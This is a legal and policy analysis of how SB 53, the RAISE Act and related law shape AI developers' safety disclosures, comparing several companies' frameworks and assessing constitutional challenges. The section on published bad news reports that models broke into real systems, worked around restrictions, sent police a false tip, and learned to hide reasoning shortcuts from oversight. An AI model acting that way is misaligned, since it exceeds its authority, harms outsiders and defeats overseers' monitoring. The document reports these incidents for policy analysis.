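Most of this research measures the threat of lawsuits by investors, who can sue on their own and share in what they recover. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under the AI laws, and the penalty is small for the companies that would pay it. These laws should therefore give developers less reason to protect themselves with vague language and readers less reason to trust precise claims. The research applies more directly to a developer that sells shares to the public, because investors could also sue over its system card.

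Securities law also benefits from share prices, which often fall when the truth about a company comes out. The fall alerts investors and helps them calculate their losses. A false claim about a safeguard against biological weapons may have no visible effect for years, because catastrophes are rare even when safeguards are poor. The 20% chance of discovery in the example of test X may therefore be much too high. At 2%, the honest developer's expected fine falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and the liar's falls from $200,000 to $20,000. With $100,000 to gain from being believed, the liar would now make the claim too, so the weak rule would lead to precise false claims rather than vague disclosures.

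Researchers can also use share prices to measure the reward for precision, but no market price measures the reward for a developer's candor about catastrophic risk. Customers, employees and officials may value that candor, but a customer choosing a chatbot may care more about its price. If the reward is small, even a modest legal risk could lead a developer to be vague.

The effect of SB 53 on disclosure would be harder to detect because only a handful of developers have to publish frameworks, whereas Badawi and Baker could look for patterns in thousands of annual reports. If one developer's framework becomes vaguer, the cause might be SB 53, a new general counsel or a competitor that copied its methods. Developers can also easily read each other's frameworks, so one company's cautious wording could spread quickly. Precise wording could spread quickly too, if customers or officials asked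 the other developers why they hadn't matched it.

The comparison with financial reporting is weakest where there is little agreed science. Accountants have shared rules for calculating earnings, and a forecast for the next quarter can be checked against the actual figure within months. No similar standard exists for deciding whether a model gives "meaningful help" with a biological weapon. Two honest laboratories could choose different tasks, volunteers and thresholds, and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Vague wording may then be the most accurate description of what a developer knows. A developer whose precise claim turns out to be wrong also has a better chance of showing that the claim was reasonable, because no standard method would have revealed the error.

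This problem affects claims about danger much more than claims about procedure. A developer's claim that it ran test X on March 3, on a particular version of the model and with a particular score, is as easy to check as most entries in a company's accounts. The securities research is therefore a better guide to how developers will describe their procedures than to how they will describe the remaining risk.

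## What have AI developers disclosed under the new laws?

AI developers have published frameworks for SB 53, but these contain few numbers and few promises that outsiders could check. Some of the same companies have published precise, unflattering accounts of what their models did. Both patterns are hard to attribute to SB 53, because companies hedged before the law existed and had other reasons to be frank.

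### How xAI's framework changed

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has moved from numerical limits to general assurances. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a system. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. On December 30, xAI (2025) repeated both limits in a new framework that it wrote to comply with SB 53. Six months later it published a version with neither.

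| | August 2025, voluntary | December 2025, for SB 53 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted questions answered | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No limit |
| Dishonesty on MASK | Less than 1 in 2 | Less than 1 in 2 | No limit |
| Tests of dangerous knowledge and skills | Four, with their names | The same four | No names |
| Size of a catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | SB 53's definition | No figure |
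| Theft of model information | Security "sufficient to prevent" theft by a motivated non-state actor | The same claim, plus encryption, access controls and monitoring | More standards and controls, but no claim that they are sufficient |

xAI published the December version two days before SB 53 took effect, so it is the best evidence of how the company first reacted to the law. In it, xAI kept its numbers, adopted the statute's lower death-toll threshold and described its security in more detail. This suggests that the false-statement rule did not immediately scare xAI into being vaguer.

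The two limits were loose, though. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK scenarios would have met the second one. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which discussed the August version, called the limits "near-meaningless" and criticized xAI for not disclosing whether it had met the first. A company takes little legal risk by promising to stay under such a loose limit, so the number of numerical limits in a framework is a poor measure of candor. The test can also change. In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI measured deception with "a modified version of the MASK dataset", so people could dispute whether a result satisfies a limit on MASK itself.

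In the June version, xAI (2026) promises to proceed with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". This is still an "if X, then Y" commitment, but xAI itself decides whether the risks are acceptable and publishes no measurable standard for deciding. The company says it "may utilize" public and internal tests of whether a model helps with weapons, so it could skip a particular test without breaking a promise.

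SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to setting capability thresholds, and California could argue that xAI no longer does. xAI could answer that it describes a process and that the law leaves the details to developers. That answer will be weaker in New York from January 1, 2027, because the RAISE Act requires a description "in detail". SB 53 also requires developers to justify any material change to a framework within 30 days. The June document does not explain why xAI removed the limits, although xAI could have explained it elsewhere.

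The June version is more candid in one respect. In December xAI wrote that its models "remain below the offensive cyber abilities of a human professional". In June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in finding targets, developing exploits and planning operations. A company worried about false statements would drop the first claim before it went out of date, and would see little risk in making the second. But models also improved in those six months, which is enough to explain the change.

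xAI had removed other numbers before SB 53 became law. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, it sketched limits for several tests of dangerous knowledge, such as a score of 15% on a virology test where expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that the August version omitted the draft's capability thresholds. In July xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The company may simply have dropped limits that its own model had already passed.

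### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the subject of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, tied specific safeguards to specific capabilities. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it is the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new document as focused on "specific regulatory obligations".

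The new framework defines its second tier of cyber capability in almost the same words that the older Preparedness Framework used for its "High" level. Under the Preparedness Framework, reaching "High" triggered a list of safeguards, including some against misalignment. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting those misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI's new framework has three tiers of cyber capability but no list of safeguards for each tier. OpenAI writes instead that it "tailors these measures to the capability of a model and its deployment, as appropriate". A watchdog could not repeat the February complaint using this document alone, because it requires no particular safeguard when a model reaches the second tier.

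OpenAI's one firm commitment is not to deploy a model without further mitigations if its remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". But deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold involves "a holistic judgment", and OpenAI doesn't publish the test scores that would indicate a crossing, though it writes that it has "pre-determined" them. It may have a good reason for withholding them, since a published score could help someone game the test, but readers have to trust that the scores exist and that OpenAI uses them.

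The framework is more specific about security. For example, OpenAI writes that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that a model normally has limited outgoing connections. The attack on Hugging Face about two months later doesn't prove that this sentence was false, because OpenAI lists it among protections against insiders, "by default" allows exceptions, and a sandbox with an unknown flaw is still a sandbox. But an investigator could compare the sentence with the company's actual settings, which is impossible with a phrase like "as appropriate". OpenAI also claims to respond to incidents "27/7/365", a typo that shows why the law covers only material false statements.

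SB 53 clearly changed one part of OpenAI's text, the threshold for severe harm. The new framework uses the statute's figures for deaths and damage, which are much lower than the threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's legal document therefore covers smaller disasters than its voluntary one, but its commitments to act against them are less specific.

### What a separate legal document does to liability

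On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It is separate from Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company said in its announcement would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive than the framework.

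Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework that SB 53 requires matters because the duty to comply applies only to the framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model for biological risks before release, and promises in its voluntary policy to have two outside laboratories repeat the test. If it releases a model without the outside tests, it has broken its voluntary policy but probably not the duty to comply. If it had put both promises in the framework, it could owe a penalty.

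The false-statement rule applies to both documents because it depends on what a statement is about. The developer would violate the rule if it claimed that the outside laboratories had repeated the test. Keeping a separate voluntary policy therefore protects a company that changes its mind, but the company can still violate the rule by lying.

Anthropic says in a footnote to its voluntary policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it. This should make little difference to how the false-statement rule applies. If the company describes how it prevents its model from helping someone make a biological weapon, that statement concerns a catastrophic risk under SB 53, whatever term the company uses.

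A court might also treat the voluntary policies as part of the companies' legal frameworks, because SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its contents rather than its title, and both policies contain protocols for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the voluntary one for details of who approves deployments. The attorney general could argue that at least those details are part of the legal framework. OpenAI would reply that the law shouldn't punish a company for volunteering more than it had to. That argument is reasonable, because companies would have good reason to stop making voluntary promises if all of them became enforceable.

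### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments

Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, even if its competitors did. It dropped that unilateral commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

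Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

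Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay development depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay as needed to match competitors if it has "strong evidence" that all of them can make such an argument. Outsiders would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken either commitment, because they would first have to show what evidence it had about its competitors.

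The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" and will grade its own progress toward. By April 2026 it had met two of them, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security, according to the version history on its page (Anthropic, 2026). Missing a goal would probably not violate SB 53, but falsely claiming to have met one could.

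Anthropic did not cite liability under SB 53 as its reason, and the dates make that explanation unlikely. Two months earlier, it had moved its legal obligations into the separate compliance framework, so it had much less reason to fear a penalty for breaking the voluntary policy. When it announced that framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic abandoned this commitment openly, but SB 53 did not stop it because the commitment was in the voluntary policy.

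Anthropic's concern about competitors is also older than SB 53. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the October 2024 version had a footnote about a competitor reaching a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the same update, Anthropic admitted it had completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months and concluded that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies. Wiener did not introduce SB 53 until January 2025, so Anthropic was already uncomfortable with exact promises when breaking them carried no fine.

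Some parts of Version 3.0 are no vaguer than Anthropic's earlier commitments. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic set one threshold at "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining or using weapons. Version 3.0 keeps nearly the same test for chemical and biological weapons, adding that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. It also commits Anthropic to filters at least as robust as its first ones. In April, after readers pointed out that a threshold for automated AI research was ambiguous, Anthropic clarified that it refers to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

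The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic promises either to maintain its safeguards as described in these reports or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". A company can keep a promise like this without following its descriptions perfectly, and readers still learn when its practice falls short.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both points seem right. The new policy gives readers a more accurate idea of what Anthropic will do, but less assurance that it will stop.

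### How independent researchers grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". These were the scores of five developers:

| | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
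|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

These grades describe frameworks from before SB 53 took effect; Anthropic's, for example, is for its May 2025 policy. They show that vagueness was normal before SB 53 penalized companies for breaking their frameworks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most companies could have been much more specific by copying their competitors, since a framework that combined the best answer to each criterion would have scored 51%.

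Google and Meta hedged different commitments. Google wrote that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary" after monitoring a released model, and that it was "aiming" to alert governments when a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety. Meta described detailed scenarios, such as an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, but it planned to look for new risks through workshops whose "exact format may vary". It would add a newly discovered risk only if a model could carry out the whole scenario.

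The ranking depends on what the graders count. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above Google because they graded only the text of the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence of a company's safety practices, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues did not judge whether a promised process would work, so a company could earn credit for a threshold that is far too high. They acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but argue that frameworks should provide this kind of accountability.

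The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades what companies disclose about building and releasing their models. SB 53 doesn't cover most of these disclosures, but one result helps show what a legal duty can do. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 index, gave xAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data because the company had provided no information. At the end of that month, xAI attached a short disclosure to its SB 53 framework, citing AB 2013, another California law. The disclosure listed public internet data, third-party data, data from users and contractors, and data xAI generated itself.

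The duty to publish apparently led xAI to give an answer where it had given none before. But the answer would fit almost any large developer, and the stated amount of data, "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens", covers a very wide range. SB 53's publication duty could produce equally vague answers. The state can check only specific claims, so it will matter how much detail California demands, which Singer and colleagues list as one of the open choices.

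### The bad news that companies published

Companies have described past incidents more precisely than their future plans. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned despite the error, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

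In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

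These reports are evidence against the prediction that liability would silence companies. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so SB 53's incident rules probably did not require most of the details. By publishing them, Anthropic made statements about its control of its models, such as the number of incidents, that the state could check for half-truths. But outsiders might have exposed some of these events anyway, since the owners of a website can notice an intrusion, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had made such escapes national news. Detecting and reporting the false tip also took two months, a delay that the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

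Google's account of a training mistake is better evidence, because outsiders had almost no way to discover the mistake. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google explained that it had accidentally penalized a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. The penalty taught the model to hide its shortcuts. It discussed them openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

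Google could benefit from this account because it supports the company's usual policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Google still gave exact figures about an embarrassing error. It could instead have written that "training choices may affect transparency", which would have carried no legal risk but given other developers no useful information.

The contrast with the frameworks fits the idea that the duty to comply discourages precision more than the false-statement rule does. This can't be the whole explanation, because companies avoided firm promises before 2026 too. The public also sees only the bad news that companies chose to publish, so a few candid reports can't show how candid a company is overall.

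### What else could explain the wording?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may have influenced the 2026 frameworks more than SB 53 did. xAI's June version cites the Code for its risk categories and doesn't mention SB 53. OpenAI wrote its framework for both the Code and SB 53. For the EU, OpenAI calls the document a "publicly available summary" of a fuller framework, so European regulators may see details that the public does not. A document written for two legal systems may also be more general than one written for either alone.

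But the Code allows companies to be specific. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, draws mainly on the Code and marks the passages that come from SB 53. Its sample cyber threshold is a model that succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A company could adopt that threshold and still comply with both the Code and SB 53.

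Another explanation is that xAI copied OpenAI. OpenAI published its framework on May 28, and xAI's version of June 30 contains several nearly identical sentences. Both companies write that they "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's document has tables of tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but xAI's has no tiers. The two companies might instead have used a common template, but either way the sentence is boilerplate in xAI's document. If xAI has no such tiers internally, the sentence could also be a false statement, and copying it without checking it would hardly be reasonable under the good-faith exception.

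In July 2025, Fortune (2025) criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. By April 2026, xAI was publishing a model card for Grok 4.20, and SB 53 required some form of this disclosure by then. Both the law and the bad publicity pushed xAI to disclose, and nothing in the card shows which mattered more.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its reports on Claude's unintended actions. A company in that position has a strong reason to disclose known problems before the sale, because investors can recover far more from it than California can fine it. Scientific uncertainty, however, can make disclosures less specific. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A vague statement may be honest if the company's own experts can't measure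 something well.

### How could researchers isolate the effect?

A before-and-after comparison of frameworks would mix these causes together. Researchers would need to compare statements that SB 53 covers with similar ones that it doesn't. The EU's Code and SB 53 both cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, is a useful comparison because the Code treats it as a major risk but SB 53 doesn't list it as a catastrophic risk.

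Suppose graders who don't know when each document appeared measure the share of sentences that an investigator could check, and find that it falls after SB 53 takes effect, from 40% to 30% for cyberattacks and weapons and from 25% to 20% for manipulation. The EU's Code, new lawyers and general caution could explain a drop of five percentage points in both. The other five points for cyberattacks and weapons would be a rough estimate of California's effect, because OpenAI calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and might change its wording on that topic for scientific reasons.

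Even a reliable estimate would combine the effects of the false-statement rule with those of the duties to publish and comply, because all three started on the same day. Blog posts and interviews could help separate these effects, since the false-statement rule covers what a company says there about catastrophic risk, while the duty to comply generally does not. If companies removed exact claims from their frameworks but kept making them in blog posts, the duty to comply would be the more likely cause. If exact claims disappeared from both, the false-statement rule would be a more plausible cause.

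The small number of companies is a serious obstacle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts only 12 companies that had published safety policies, and some of them may not be large frontier developers under SB 53. A new general counsel at one company could change the average. The baseline would also have to come from before January 2025, because companies could have begun preparing once Wiener introduced the bill.

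New York's law will not provide a clean test, because California's rule already covers the same statements. The first penalty for a false statement might provide a better one. If developers soon rewrote their claims about catastrophic risk but left similar claims about other harms alone, the penalty would probably be the reason. Internal drafts would be even more direct evidence. A lawyer's note such as "delete the 5% limit because of SB 53" would be more informative than any count of hedges, and lawsuits like California's case against OpenAI could uncover such drafts.

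## Could courts or the federal government remove these provisions?

A developer facing a penalty could ask a court to strike down the false-statement rule as a violation of free speech. The court would probably uphold the rule for factual claims about a developer's own tests and safeguards, but it might protect opinions and contributions to policy debate. The duties to publish frameworks and reports are easier to challenge, because they force companies to speak. Congress could override all of these provisions, but the president can't do so by executive order.

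### Is a system card like an advertisement?

The First Amendment protects advertising less than other speech, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) that it does not protect false or misleading advertising at all. One reason is that sellers can usually check claims about their own products. Another is that the profit motive will keep them advertising even if the law makes them more careful.

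A product page that tells hospitals how many dangerous requests a filter blocked is clearly commercial speech. A system card is less clear because it doesn't propose a sale, but California's courts define commercial speech broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), Nike had responded to criticism of its Asian suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to university athletic directors. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that these were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers. That reasoning would cover most of a system card, although federal courts don't have to follow it.

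The false-statement rule covers more than commercial speech, because it depends on a statement's subject and not on whether the company is selling something. For example, a chief executive might tell a legislative committee that her company's models pose no serious danger and that the state needs no new AI law. This is political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.

### When may a state punish false speech outside advertising?

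*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) is the leading case. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. A federal law made that lie a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 and rejected the government's argument that false statements have no constitutional protection.

The six justices in the majority did not agree on a test. Four wanted the government to meet a very demanding standard. Justices Breyer and Kagan used a more flexible one, under which a ban on lies is easier to defend if it requires proof of harm or covers only situations where harm is likely. All six accepted that governments may punish fraud, perjury and lies to federal officials.

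The materiality requirement helps California distinguish its rule from the law in *Alvarez*, which applied even to an idle boast. SB 53's rule covers only material statements about catastrophic risk, made by the company that knows most about it. The Court suggested in *Alvarez* that the government could expose liars by publishing a list of medal winners. California can't expose false statements this way, because only the developer has the true test results.

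A developer would reply that SB 53, unlike a fraud suit, requires no proof that the statement deceived or harmed anyone. That omission is the rule's main constitutional weakness. The state's best answer is that officials and researchers rely on these statements to decide whether a model needs attention.

The good-faith exception also helps the state defend the rule in court. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court held that states may not impose defamation liability without fault, because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes will also avoid saying true things. SB 53 excuses a developer that was honest and careful. But public officials who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker lied or was reckless about the truth, and a developer could argue that its statements deserve the same protection because they contribute to a debate about catastrophes.

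The burden of proof could also matter. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Court let Illinois sue fundraisers who had allegedly misled donors about how much of their money would go to veterans, partly because Illinois had to prove a knowing falsehood by clear and convincing evidence. SB 53 requires much less of the state, especially if, as *Simpson* suggests, the developer has to prove its own good faith. A court worried about this could make the state prove carelessness, at least when a statement wasn't commercial.

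### Opinions, forecasts and unsettled science

Opinions and forecasts create a different problem, because a court may have no reliable way to decide whether they are false. Suppose a developer writes, in a public comment opposing a bill, that no current model could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and biologists disagree about whether that is true. If the attorney general could sue whenever he sided with the biologists who reject the claim, developers would have reason to avoid the debate.

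*ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013) offers a sensible way to handle such cases. A drug maker sued over a scientific article that linked its product to more deaths than a competitor's. A federal appeals court in New York held that conclusions on a subject of genuine scientific disagreement cannot support a false-advertising claim if the authors accurately described their data and methods. By the same reasoning, the developer could defend its conclusion about novices but could be liable for inventing the trial behind it.

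A court could limit SB 53's false-statement rule without striking it down, because the law is severable. If one provision or application is invalid, the rest remains in force. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court also made it hard to strike down a whole law on free-speech grounds without examining the full range of cases it covers. Most cases under this rule would probably involve test results, safeguards and compliance, where it is easiest to defend constitutionally.

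### Why an order to speak is easier to challenge

A company can comply with a ban on lying by staying silent, but it can't comply with a duty to publish that way. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a lenient test for laws that require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services, but courts disagree about how far that test extends.

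In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, considered a California law requiring large social media platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The state called this a transparency measure, but the judges thought it made companies take a position on controversial questions in terms the state had chosen. They held that the reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. California later settled and agreed not to enforce it.

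The same court had ruled similarly a few weeks earlier in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), about a law that required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children. That decision may be a greater threat to SB 53, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments. A developer could argue that California is forcing it to give an opinion on whether its product might kill people.

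California could answer that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with numbers and listed kinds of harm, while "hate speech" has no agreed meaning. The law also lets developers choose their own thresholds and describe their procedures in their own words. This answer is strong for facts, such as which tests a company ran, but weaker for the company's judgment about what the results mean.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

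xAI's pending challenge to AB 2013 may clarify how these precedents apply to AI. The California law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data on 12 topics. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

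On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that he treated the disclosures as likely commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", according to *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026). California replied that information helping consumers choose between models is "classic commercial speech", as quoted in *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (MLex, 2026).

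The appeals court heard arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 leaves that question open because it doesn't define how detailed a summary must be. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28. Developers must comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so xAI could lose it and still continue the case.

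In the legal commentary *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) sees a practical difficulty with xAI's trade-secret claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published general summaries of their training data without apparent trouble. xAI also argues on free-speech grounds that courts should confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising. Sokhansanj warns that this would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question, along with many financial, environmental and safety disclosures.

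xAI's arguments would apply very differently to the two parts of SB 53:

| xAI's argument | Against SB 53's duties to publish | Against its false-statement rule |
|---|---|---|
| The state may not compel speech | Carries over, especially where a developer must judge how dangerous its model is | Does not carry over, because a developer may stay silent |
| *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising | Carries over | Does not carry over, because the rule orders no disclosure |
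| Publication takes trade secrets | Weak, because developers may redact trade secrets | Does not carry over |
| The law is too vague | Carries over in part, because SB 53 doesn't set a level of detail | Carries over in part, though courts have long experience with words like "misleading" |

A victory for xAI could therefore damage SB 53 even if the false-statement rule survived. If developers no longer had to publish anything, the rule would still punish careless statements, but they could avoid that risk by saying nothing. This would make the forum commenter's worry that the rule would discourage discussion of catastrophic risk much more plausible.

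No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act directly. One reason may be that the large developers were already publishing safety policies, so complying is less of a burden for them than a public fight over the right to make misleading safety claims. The first serious challenge to the false-statement rule may come from a company that a state has already sued.

### What an executive order can and can't do

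Federal law can displace, or "preempt," state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, and a federal regulation can too if Congress gave the agency authority to adopt it. An executive order directs federal agencies but doesn't repeal state laws.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain money from a federal broadband program. A state might change its law to keep the money or avoid a lawsuit, but the law remains in force until the state changes it, a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

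Colorado shows how that pressure might work. xAI sued over the state's AI Act on April 9, 2026, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, and the Justice Department also sued. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. The suits may have contributed to the change, although Colorado had delayed its law before either suit was filed.

Broadband Breakfast mentions no Justice Department suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act in its account of the year's federal efforts. If the department sued, it would need a legal basis beyond the president's policy. The order suggests the argument that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument would be hard to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs,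 even though almost all the affected farms were in other states.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That may be too broad, since valid federal regulations can preempt state law, but a policy statement isn't a regulation. The theory also fits SB 53's false-statement rule badly, because the FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and a company can easily obey both that ban and SB 53's rule by telling the truth.

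### What Congress might do

Congress has the power to remove the state rules, but its members have not agreed on how much to replace. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were trying again to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That description would almost certainly have covered SB 53.

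The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced with other members on July 23, is narrower. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A false-statement rule about catastrophic risk looks like a rule on risk transparency, but California could argue that its rule is not "new" because companies already had a duty not to deceive the public.

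On November 19, after the elections, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The result would depend on how courts compared the laws. For example, if Congress required annual audits but punished only false statements that a company knew were false, courts comparing the laws as a whole might find SB 53 weaker because it doesn't require audits. If they compared one provision at a time, California's false-statement rule would survive because it also covers false statements made carelessly.

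Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes a law that simply overrides SB 53 less likely. They would still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber, to enact a law of their own. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to persist but thinks a federal standard is possible.

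### What would remain

If a court or Congress removed these provisions, other laws would still restrict developers from lying about safety. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state law, which should include California's Unfair Competition Law. Federal securities law would also remain, because preemption displaces only state law.

States already use general laws this way. For example, the Florida Attorney General's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's deceptive-practices act and common law. The suit accuses the company of concealing serious risks while marketing ChatGPT, Fortune (2026) reported. A developer that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary safety framework could face a similar suit.

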